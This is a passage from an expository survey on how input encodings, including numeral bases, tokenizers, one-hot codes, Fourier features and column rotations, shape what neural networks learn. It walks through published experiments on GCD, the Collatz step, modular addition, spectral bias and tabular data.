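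The last digits of a number determine whether it is divisible by f only if f divides the base or one of its powers. If n has last digit d in base B, then n = qB + d for some integer q. Any f that divides B also divides qB, so it divides n exactly when it divides d. In base 10, the last digit determines divisibility by 2 and by 5, and the last two digits determine divisibility by 4, because 4 divides 100. But 7 divides no power of 10, so one in seven of the numbers with any given ending is a multiple of 7, and the ending gives no information about divisibility by 7. A test for 7 needs every digit, and one such test multiplies the digits, from right to left, by 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, repeating, and checks whether 7 divides the sum of the products.

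If a network followed the rules perfectly, its accuracy would be the probability that no prime outside the base divides both numbers. A prime p divides both with probability 1/p², so this probability is 6/π² divided by the factor (1 − 1/p²) for each prime p that divides the base. The table compares this predicted accuracy with Charton's measurements. The last two columns are for networks trained on a different mixture of numbers.

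| Base | Accuracy by the rules | Measured accuracy | GCDs up to 100 learned | Accuracy, log-uniform training | GCDs learned, log-uniform training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 | 94.4% | 25 |
| 10 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 | 97.6% | 48 |
| 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2 | 97.4% | 43 |
| 15 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 | 97.8% | 52 |
| 30 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 | 98.2% | 56 |
| 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 | 97.2% | 44 |
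| 420 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 | 98.1% | 59 |

Charton's appendix uses a different formula for bases with several prime factors, which predicts 80.3% for base 15. The product above is much closer to the measured 71.7%.

The base affected accuracy far more than network size did. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% and one with over 700 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size reached about 61%. LSTMs showed the same pattern, learning two GCDs in base 31 and more than 30 in base 420.

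The base determines which pairs a network can distinguish, and the training data determine its output for each group of pairs it can't distinguish. Charton also trained base-10 networks on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. These networks still grouped together all pairs whose GCD is 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on, but no GCD was the most common in that group. One network output 1 for the whole group, then mostly 19 after another 300,000 examples, then 73 after 300,000 more. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, although the groups barely changed.

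Networks can eventually learn primes that don't divide the base, especially if the base is large. In base 1000, a network had learned only GCDs that are products of 2s and 5s after 25 million examples, and for a long time it seemed to learn nothing more. Then its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within 1.5 million examples.

Changing the training data helped much more. Charton drew the numbers *log-uniformly*, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit numbers, and still tested on uniform pairs. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 99% in every base. The gap between bases 11 and 420 shrank from 35 percentage points to less than one, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the combination of base and training data. The networks still learn different numbers of GCDs in different bases, from 25 in base 2 to 73 in base 2401, but this barely affects accuracy because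 most random pairs have a small GCD.

### The long Collatz step

Each step of the Collatz sequence halves an even number or replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, the sequence is 11, 17, 26, 13, so the long step takes 7 to 13, applying the odd rule k = 3 times and halving k′ = 1 time.

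In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 Transformers to compute the long step, each with numbers written in a different base from 2 to 57. Each network trained on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10¹², and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was correct. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was at least 88% in every even base except 38, and below 80% in most odd bases.

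The accuracies cluster at a few levels, which match a property of the function. The odd rule turns n + 1 into 3(n + 1)/2, so k is the number of times 2 divides n + 1, which is also the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 bits of n determine both k and k′. For example, every number that ends in 001 has k = k′ = 1.

| k, k′ | Last bits of n | Share of odd numbers | Running total |
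|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 001 | 25% | 25% |
| 2, 1 | 1011 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1, 2 | 1101 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3, 1 | 00111 | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 1, 3 | 00101 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 2, 2 | 10011 | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| 4, 1 | 101111 | 3.125% | 71.875% |

Once the endings are long enough, a network gets either more than 95% or less than 1% of the numbers with a given ending right. The base-3 network learned only the first row of the table, and the base-11 network learned the first two. The networks for eight odd bases stopped after the fourth row, and those for eleven other odd bases stopped after the seventh. Accuracy jumped each time a network learned a new ending, and the networks learned the endings in the same order in every base. The base-15 and base-17 networks were both about 81% accurate, and on the same 100,000 test numbers they were both right or both wrong 98% of the time.

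A number's last bits are easy to find when it is written in an even base. The last digit gives the last five bits in base 32, the last three in base 24, and only the last one in base 10. In an odd base, the last digit gives no information about the last bits, and even telling whether a number ends in 01 or 11 in binary takes a weighted sum of all its digits modulo 4. As with the bits in the parity problem, no small group of digits helps.

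Some odd bases have simpler weights than others. In base 9, a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 8, and the same holds for base 17 with 16 and base 33 with 32. These three bases were among the five best odd bases, at 82% to 89%. Their simpler weights may explain this, but differences between single bases may not be reliable, because base 7 reached 37% instead of 70% in the paper's second set of baseline results.

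The networks' mistakes were also regular. In both odd and even bases, the networks halved too few times, and the base affected only the form of the mistake. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or a larger power of 2. In base 27, a quarter of all answers were even, although the long step always ends at an odd number. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks learned to end their answers with an odd digit. When they halved too few times, they gave an odd number close to the resulting even one. In base 26, the difference was usually 1, 13 or 169.

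To test whether the networks first convert their input to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained Transformers on 700 million numbers to convert from 14 bases into base 2, 8, 24 or 32. Only 8 of 108 networks reached 98% accuracy. Six of them converted from base 4 to bases 2, 8 and 32, and two converted from base 12 to base 24. The networks that converted base 4 or 36 into base 24 reached between 1% and 47%, and all the others stayed below 0.2%.

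Charton and Narayanan conclude that this refutes their hypothesis. It does show that the odd-base networks almost certainly don't write out the whole number in binary. But the last few bits are enough to determine k and k′ in the long step, while the conversion test required up to 40 correct bits in a row, so a network could fail the test and still compute the remainder modulo 16. How an odd-base network finds the last few bits is still unknown.

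Another experiment by Charton and Narayanan makes this harder to explain. They trained networks to output only k and k′, which seems easier because it requires no arithmetic on large numbers. With a base that is a power of 2, the networks were always right. With odd bases, every network answered "1, 1" for every input, which is right 25% of the time, although networks in most of the same bases had learned to tell several endings apart when they had to compute the whole long step. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on "1, 1" because this answer gets at least one of the two numbers right for 75% of inputs, so small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

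The base therefore affected how much a network learned in both tasks, but it affected the order of learning only for the GCD. Base-2 networks learned the powers of 2 first, while base-11 networks learned only 11. How often each case occurs in training cannot explain this, because a GCD of 3 is over 100 times as common as a GCD of 32, yet the base-2 network learned 32 and not 3.

For the long Collatz step, frequency could explain the order in which the networks learned the endings. A pair k, k′ has probability 2^−(k+k′), so the endings learned first were also the most common. Charton and Narayanan tried training data in which large values of k were as common as small ones, but every odd-base network then scored close to 0 on ordinary numbers, so there was no order to compare. The shared order might come from the function, the training data, or both.

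The GCD and the long step also differ in structure, which could matter. The GCD has separate parts, such as divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and the base makes some of them much easier than others. The long step has only one sequence of bits to recover. A base can make the whole sequence easier or harder but cannot easily change which bits come first.

### One token per number

Numbers written as digits can share parts, such as the 1 in 14 and 15. If each number has its own token instead, 14 has no more in common with 15 than with 93. Researchers often use this one-token encoding to study *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p. For example, 3 + 4 = 0 and 5 + 6 = 4 modulo 7.

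Swapping the names 4 and 6 in every example turns 3 + 4 = 0 into 3 + 6 = 0, and 2 + 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 6. The new table no longer looks like addition, but it is exactly as hard for the network to learn, because the symmetry argument for one-hot inputs applies to any renaming of the numbers. If π is the renaming, the network learns a ∘ b = π(π⁻¹(a) + π⁻¹(b)), and its chances of success do not depend on π. The closeness of 3 and 4 therefore does not affect learning.

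When numbers are written as digits, the symmetry is much smaller. Swapping the digits 4 and 6 everywhere is harmless, because each digit is a token. But swapping the numbers 14 and 16 while leaving 24 and 26 alone breaks the pattern that relates numbers with the same last digit.

A network with one token per number can still generalise because each number occurs in many pairs, as with the separate codes for drinks and sizes. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trains a network on 30% of them. Each number appears as the first term in about 34 training pairs and as the second term in about 34.

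Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks can learn small operation tables long after memorising the training examples. Accuracy on unseen examples stays at chance and then rises to 100%, a pattern they call *grokking*. Each number and symbol is a separate token, and the learned vectors sometimes reveal the structure of the operation.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small Transformers solve modular addition. The networks place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating. For a frequency j, the number a sits at the angle 2πja/p, and the identity

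cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

gives the position of a + b from the positions of a and b. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πj(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 113 and j = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer still averages 1, but its neighbour averages −0.39. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies. It also reports that one-layer MLPs use all the available frequencies, while one-layer Transformers use far fewer.

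Nanda and colleagues also found that gradual changes underlie the sudden improvement. They divide training into three phases, in which the network first memorises the examples, then builds the circuit that rotates, and finally removes the memorised answers.

The renaming argument also predicts that, when p is prime, a network trained on the whole addition table is equally likely to use any frequency. Multiplying every number by 3 maps the table onto itself, since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. With p = 23, frequency 1 is a smooth wave over the numbers in order and frequency 11 changes sign at almost every step, yet the network is equally likely to use either. The usual measure of complexity, which counts high frequencies as complex, therefore does not match any bias of this network.

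In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this prediction. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on the full table for p = 23, with one-hot inputs. After training, each unit's input weights formed a cosine wave of a single frequency, and the units together covered all 11 frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that the frequency that comes to dominate each unit is the one whose random starting weights are largest and best aligned between the unit's inputs and outputs.

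Learning these waves requires more than the fixed features of a kernel model. In the kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld study, the score for each answer c on a new pair is a function of a plus a function of b. If a model scored every pair this way, the right answers would get the same total score over the whole table as the answers that are one too high, so the model could not always be right. *Why Do You Grok?*, by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, studies the early phase of training, in which a network behaves roughly like a kernel model. It proves that a learner with the renaming symmetry must see a constant fraction of all p² pairs to have a small error in this phase.

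Multiplication shows how an analyst's encoding can mislead. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero number is a power of 3. Replacing each number by its exponent, called its *discrete logarithm*, turns multiplication into addition modulo 6. For example, 2 × 6 = 12 leaves the remainder 5. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, the exponent of 5. For a network with one token per number, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same problem as adding modulo 6. Likewise, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is the same problem as adding modulo 112. Only zero needs separate treatment.

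Earlier researchers thought that networks use a more complicated method for multiplication than for addition, because the learned vectors seemed to contain all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to listing the numbers in their usual order before computing the frequencies. When the numbers are listed in order of their discrete logarithms, the vectors contain only a few frequencies. The network's weights are the same in both analyses, so the learned function looks complex only because of the order in which the analyst lists the numbers, as with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of parity.

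Some recent work builds the circle into the encoding. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), one method gives the network the point (cos(2πx/q), sin(2πx/q)) for each number x, where q is the modulus. This makes 3 and 4 neighbours, and assigning the numbers to different points on the circle would make the problem harder. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which wave-based vectors sped up learning and reduced grokking.

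Comparisons of input encodings can change several things at once. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) start some Transformers with vectors made of sine and cosine waves and others with random vectors. Their main wave-based version also rescales the network's internal vectors to length 1, computes the output differently and drops weight decay. Any difference from the standard Transformer cannot be attributed to the starting vectors alone, so they also compare their chosen frequencies with random sets of frequencies and with no waves.

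Language models learn the structure of numerals from the training text, so a model would learn equally well if someone swapped 4 and 6 consistently throughout. But the text uses numbers unevenly, and round numbers are especially common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies the learned vectors of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3, Meta's open language model. It finds strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors of several kinds of network, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs. A simple classifier could read remainders, such as a number's last digit, from the vectors of a Transformer but not from those of an LSTM, so the waves are necessary for this but not sufficient.

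### How language models split numbers

A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens for a language model, and different models' tokenizers cut numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. In the latter models, a longer number needs several tokens, and the tokenizer can group its digits from the left or from the right.

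*Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. The token 123 then stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 (123, 456, 7) but for 12,300 in 12345 (123, 45). Grouping from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 12, 345. The last token then always counts ones and the token before it always counts thousands, so a model can add the two numbers by adding matching tokens. Here 567 + 345 = 912 and 234 + 12 = 246, which gives 1,246,912. With groups from the left, a carry can also change how the answer splits, since 9999 is 999, 9 but 10000 is 100, 00.

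Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that grouping digits into tokens from the left lowers accuracy in arithmetic, and that grouping from the right or using single digits helps. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work for an improvement of up to 20% from grouping from the right. It also notes that a model still has to infer from a token's position whether 123 means 123 or 123,000. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason Arcee's language model groups digits from the right.

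*TokEval* (2026) proposes ways to measure how a tokenizer splits numbers. One score compares where the tokenizer splits a number with where grouping its digits in threes from the right would split it. For 1234567, the ideal splits come after the first and fourth digits. A tokenizer that groups from the left splits after the third and sixth, so it gets the lowest score, 0. Both methods split a six-digit number in the middle, so the score is 1. Another measure checks whether numbers of equal length always split in the same way. A tokenizer that always groups from the left gets a perfect score on this measure, so a consistent encoding can still be poor for addition.

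A tokenizer also affects a model's *outputs*, because language models write their answers one token at a time. To answer 347 + 231, a model with a token for 578 has to find all three digits in one step, while a model with digit tokens takes three steps. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied the input and output tokenization separately. They trained small four-layer Transformers to add three-digit numbers, and wrote the digits in reverse order so that carries run in the direction of writing. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best networks of each kind.

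| Input numbers | Output number | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | Digits | 98.6% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output encoding causes the difference, because networks with the same output tokens had similar training curves regardless of their input tokens. The final accuracies support a weaker conclusion, since the two mixed versions did about equally well and only the networks with whole-number tokens on both sides fell clearly behind. Choosing the five best networks also hides how often training failed.

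Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the digits of the answer from each network's internal state just before it began to write. In networks that wrote the answer digit by digit, the classifiers could recover only the first digit to be written. In networks that wrote it as one token, they could recover all three digits by the last layer. How the input was tokenized made little difference. When the researchers wrote numbers in the usual order, where the first digit can depend on a carry from later digits, the classifiers could also partly recover later digits in the networks that wrote digit by digit.

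These networks are tiny, and Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot predict how large the effect is in practice. Evidence from large models is hard to interpret because the models differ in many other ways. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested language models on arithmetic with numbers in several formats. Most did almost as well as with plain numbers, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse. Gemini was the only tested model with one token per digit, so its result seems to conflict with the finding that single-digit tokens help. The paper says the tokenizer alone cannot explain the result.

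Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how their models split numbers into tokens, while 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference. In those 83 papers, differences in scores may partly reflect differences in encoding.

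## Real-valued inputs that are rescaled, rotated or expanded

A temperature or a position is already a number, so it needs no tokenizer, but someone still has to choose its unit and zero point, and may take its logarithm or combine it with other columns. A "simple" function of such inputs is often one with low frequency, and frequency depends on the axis along which the analyst measures it.

### A square wave on a line and on a circle

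Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and let the label be the sign of sin(2πkx). For k = 10, the sine wave crosses zero at 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 19/20, so a rule that uses x alone needs 2k − 1 = 19 thresholds. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function with at most one more piece than it has hidden units. Each piece can cross zero only once, so the network needs at least 19 pieces, and therefore at least 18 hidden units.

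If the network instead receives the pair (cos 2πkx, sin 2πkx), the label is the sign of the second number, so a single threshold can compute it without a hidden layer.

For k above 1, the pair is not strictly an encoding, because different items share a code. When k = 10, for example, x values of 0.03 and 0.13 map to the same point on the circle. A network given only the pair therefore cannot label the left half of the interval 1 and the right half 0, although this takes only one threshold on x. Adding x as a third input makes the codes distinct again, and this labelling and the one that repeats ten times then need one threshold each. But choosing k = 10 requires knowing in advance that the label repeats ten times, which is most of what a network would have to learn.

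### Spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The training set was 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so that fitting the high frequencies first would have reduced the error more.

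The same researchers moved the trained weights slightly in random directions, and the high-frequency waves deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency ones. They infer that the weights that express high frequencies fill only a small volume of weight space. If so, high-frequency functions should also have a low prior P(f).

One experiment added a wave as noise to the labels of handwritten digit images. Low-frequency waves harmed the network's predictions, but high-frequency waves had little effect on its best score because the network fitted the true labels before the noise.

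In these experiments the frequency is measured in the inputs that the network receives. Rahaman and colleagues then varied the encoding. Each item is a number z between 0 and 1, and the target is a function of z, but the network receives a point in the plane:

γ(z) = (1 + ½ sin 2πLz) (cos 2πz, sin 2πz).

For L = 0 these points form a circle, and for L = 20 they form a flower with 20 petals. The target was a sum of waves with frequencies from 20 to 200 in z. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner and its error was lower. More petals also gave higher accuracy on yes/no labels made from a single wave of up to 400 cycles.

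This happens because the point covers about 6.3 units of distance per unit of z on the circle, but up to 63 on the sides of the petals in a 20-petal flower. A wave in the plane with three cycles per unit of distance therefore produces at most about 19 cycles per unit of z on the circle, but up to 190 on the flower. The network can compute a function that varies slowly with its input but quickly with z.

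The flower also shows that the items may determine little about how a network labels the rest of the plane. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights were both almost perfect on the curve but labeled the rest of the plane very differently. A frequency score computed over the whole plane would mostly measure regions that contain no items, like the twelve unused strings in the one-hot code for the seasons.

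*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) also finds that networks learn low frequencies first. But it proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot represent odd frequencies above 1 unless it has threshold terms. For points on a circle around the origin, this follows from ReLU(u) = ½u + ½|u|. The ½u terms add up to a linear function, which has frequency 1. The ½|u| terms add up to a function that takes the same value at opposite points of the circle, which rules out frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on. Without threshold terms, the network can approximate a function with four cycles around the circle but not one with three, so a lower frequency is not always easier for it to learn.

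*Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2024) still finds that ordinary training learns high frequencies slowly. Its remedy is to train one shallow network at a time, each on top of the previous ones, so that each only has to learn a low-frequency function of its input. Composing low-frequency functions can produce a high-frequency one. For example, a function that rises and falls once between 0 and 1 can rise and fall 16 times when applied five times in a row.

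Rahaman and colleagues describe a bias in what networks learn first, but Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that even untrained ReLU networks with random weights prefer low frequencies, which suggests that training is not the only cause. This preference can disappear with other activation functions.

### Fourier features

A network can store a picture by learning to map each pixel's position to its colour, but the picture comes out blurred if the network is given the two coordinates directly. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) explains the blur by treating a very wide network, trained in very small steps, as a kernel model. The kernel, called the *neural tangent kernel*, is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The training error splits into components,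 and component i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t the number of steps and λᵢ an eigenvalue of the kernel. On raw coordinates, the eigenvalues fall rapidly as frequency rises. If the eigenvalue for a fine detail is 1,000 times smaller than the one for the broad outline, the network needs 1,000 times as many steps to fit that detail.

The remedy is to replace the position v with a list of waves, cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v), for many frequencies b. The inner product of two such codes is a sum of terms cos(2πb·(v₁ − v₂)), by the identity for the cosine of a difference. It depends only on the difference between the two positions, so the kernel is the same across the whole picture, which is not true for raw coordinates. Higher frequencies make the similarity fall off faster with distance, so the network can give neighbouring pixels different colours.

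If the similarity between the codes for two pixels falls off so fast with distance that neighbouring pixels look unrelated, the code behaves like a one-hot code and the network can't fill in a missing pixel. Tancik and colleagues saw the beginning of this effect in networks trained on 32 points of a random curve. Giving high frequencies more weight in the code lowered the training error, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate weight.

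They also compared four encodings on practical tasks. For pictures, they trained one network per picture on a quarter of its pixels and tested it on the rest. Scores in decibels rise by 10 when the mean squared error falls tenfold. The score for 3D shapes is the overlap between the true and learned shapes.

| Task | Raw coordinates | One wave per axis | Many waves along the axes | Waves in random directions |
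|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (dB) | 19.32 | 21.71 | 24.95 | 25.57 |
| Images of text (dB) | 18.40 | 20.48 | 27.57 | 30.47 |
| 3D shapes (overlap) | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| New views of a 3D scene (dB) | 22.41 | 23.16 | 25.28 | 25.48 |

For images of text, the 12-decibel gain from the first column to the last means the squared error is about 16 times smaller. Within each task, every column used the same network and training examples.

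The results depended strongly on the spread of the distribution from which the researchers drew the random frequencies, but hardly at all on its shape. They tuned the spread for each task on separate examples. Letting gradient descent adjust the frequencies together with the weights did not improve the results. Someone therefore has to build information about how much fine detail to expect into the encoding. This is a weaker hint than k = 10 in the square wave, since it gives only a typical scale and not the answer's exact frequency.

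### Rotating the columns of a table

Tancik and colleagues note that waves along the axes favour data whose detail also runs along the axes. Tables are an extreme case because each column, such as age or weight, has its own meaning, and mixing columns usually produces a quantity with no meaning.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compares three methods based on decision trees with four kinds of neural network on 45 tables, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. The researchers tried about 400 random settings for each method on each table. The tree-based methods performed better at every search budget, including the default settings alone.

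To find out why, the researchers took 15 tables with numerical columns and yes/no labels, gave each column a bell-shaped distribution, and multiplied the rows by a random rotation matrix. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the inverse matrix undoes it. The residual network, an MLP with extra connections that skip layers, kept about the same accuracy. The tree methods and the Transformer lost enough accuracy to reverse the ranking, which put the networks ahead of the trees and the residual network ahead of the Transformer.

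Rotating the inputs can increase the number of splits a decision tree needs, because each split uses only one column. Suppose two columns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends on which is larger. After a 45-degree rotation, one threshold on one column separates the labels. In the original columns, a tree that cuts the square into 25 vertical strips, each with its own threshold, uses 49 splits and still mislabels 1% of the square. A random rotation of a real table turns single thresholds into diagonal boundaries of this kind.

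The network's insensitivity to rotation also has a drawback. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that for any learner with rotation symmetry, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Suppose the label is the sign of one column among 1,000. A learner that considers single columns has 1,000 candidates, and if each wrong column matches the label half the time, every example eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. After 20 examples, almost certainly only the right column is left. A learner with rotation symmetry does exactly as well on the original table as on a rotated one, where the label depends on an unknown direction in 1,000 dimensions, so it must in effect estimate about 1,000 numbers. Gradient descent on a fully connected network has this symmetry under the conditions given earlier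 for its starting weights.

Irrelevant columns are common in practice. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when Grinsztajn and colleagues removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important. Adding columns of random numbers widened the gap between the MLP-like networks and the other methods, and removing unimportant columns narrowed it. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies the same reasoning to searches for unusual particle collisions. It predicts that rotating the inputs should badly hurt the performance of boosted trees but not of networks, and that without rotation the trees' lead should grow with the number of uninformative features.

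One remedy is to turn each numerical column into its own vector before the network mixes the columns. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko proposed several such embeddings in 2022, including one that uses periodic functions, like Fourier features, and one that sorts values into bins chosen using the labels. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that the periodic functions may help the network learn high frequencies, and that the bins may make the target smoother. But since very different embeddings all seem to help, they suspect that much of the benefit comes from breaking the rotation symmetry.

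Their other main finding is that the networks apparently did not use irregular, high-frequency patterns in the data. Smoothing the training labels, so that rows with similar values received similar labels, clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but barely changed that of the networks. On the two most important columns of an electricity dataset, a random forest with default settings reached 85% test accuracy and an MLP 80%. The forest had learned irregular changes along the date column that the MLP had missed.

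Trees and networks also differ in which changes of encoding affect them. Replacing income with its logarithm keeps the rows in the same order, so a tree finds the same splits, except that a threshold may fall at a different point between two neighbouring values. The logarithm does change the problem for a network, which is why the researchers gave the columns a bell-shaped distribution before training networks.

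The ranking of the methods has become less clear. The gap usually shrank with 50,000 training rows instead of 10,000, though few tables were large enough for this test. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) returned to 16 of the classification tables in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. Standard MLPs still generally did worse than trees, but the gap closed when the researchers fitted the activation functions to each table.

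### Units and availability

The unit of a column is also part of its encoding. A distance expressed in centimetres is a number 100 times as large as the same distance in metres, so the weights that multiply it get larger gradient steps. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied how such differences in scale affect learning when two features both predict the label.

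Hermann and colleagues separate a feature's *predictivity*, the probability that its sign matches the label, from its *availability*, the factors that make a network more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify. This definition could become circular, like a measure of simplicity computed from the learner's own probabilities. They avoid this by naming two factors in advance and testing them. *Amplification* is the size of the feature in the input, and *nesting* is the number of random nonlinear layers that hide it. Paren borrowed the idea and used parity length as an inverse measure of availability.

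In the main experiments, each item has a core feature with predictivity 0.9 and a shortcut feature with the same or lower predictivity. The researchers multiply each feature by its own scale factor, place it along its own random direction in 100 dimensions, and add the two vectors. They compare a trained MLP with the best possible classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because the two features are correlated. When both features had predictivity 0.9, the MLP relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut had predictivity 0.85 but was 64 times as large, the MLP relied on it more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks did so to a greater extent. Networks without a nonlinear activation function showed little of this bias. Passing the core feature through more random layers than the shortcut had a similar effect to shrinking the core feature.

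The theory behind these results treats a network with one hidden layer as a kernel model, with some approximations. It predicts no bias in the linear case. With ReLU units, it predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the scale factor and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut 0.85 (μ = 1.04), the shortcut should have more influence once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theory doesn't predict how much more, and the effect appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure that the researchers use. The effect may well be tiny near the threshold, and their experiments with vectors used much larger ratios.

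In images, a feature's size plays the role of the scale factor. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. The researchers also used photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. When the bird and background matched different labels, the network did better if the researchers had enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

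Differences in units are usually removed by standardising each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This works completely when each feature has its own column, because metres and centimetres then give the same numbers. But in the vector experiments, every column is a mixture of both features. Standardising would scale up the columns in which the shortcut happens to be weak, and a rough calculation for random directions suggests that this would reduce a ratio of 64 to about 8, but not to 1. Photographs have the same problem, because rescaling pixel values doesn't change how much of the image the background fills. Hermann and colleagues normalised their photographs, and the effect of the background remained.

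*Whitening* rotates the data to uncorrelated axes and gives each axis the same spread. After whitening, the data for ratios of 64 and 1 differ only by a rotation, so a learner with rotation symmetry must treat them alike. But whitening also enlarges directions that contain only measurement noise.

### Measuring complexity on a warped axis

Standardising inputs can change a function's measured complexity as well as what a network learns, because frequency is counted per unit of input. The two studies by Teney and his colleagues use different measures of complexity, which standardising affects differently.

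*Neural Redshift* draws random weights, evaluates the network on a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1, and scores the outputs by their average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, their average order in a polynomial decomposition, and a Lempel-Ziv count. The three scores agree closely, but they are all computed on the same grid and so depend on the same axes.

ReLU networks scored low for complexity at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations scored higher with more layers or larger weights. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, reduced complexity or its dependence on weight size. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity. *Neural Redshift* concludes that a bias towards simplicity is not a general property of neural networks.

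The results on weight size also apply to the units of the inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer weights affect the output only through their products with the inputs, and scaling all the output weights together only changes the height of the function, which the Fourier score ignores. Multiplying all the weights by 10 while keeping the thresholds fixed therefore has the same effect on the score as multiplying the inputs by 10. So a tanh network that looks simple on inputs between −1 and 1 can look complex on inputs between −10 and 10. Changing the units matters much less for ReLU networks, because as the inputs grow, the thresholds become negligible and the function approaches one that is a straight line along every ray from the origin. ReLU networks should therefore keep their low complexity when the units change, while tanh networks with ordinary weights should not.

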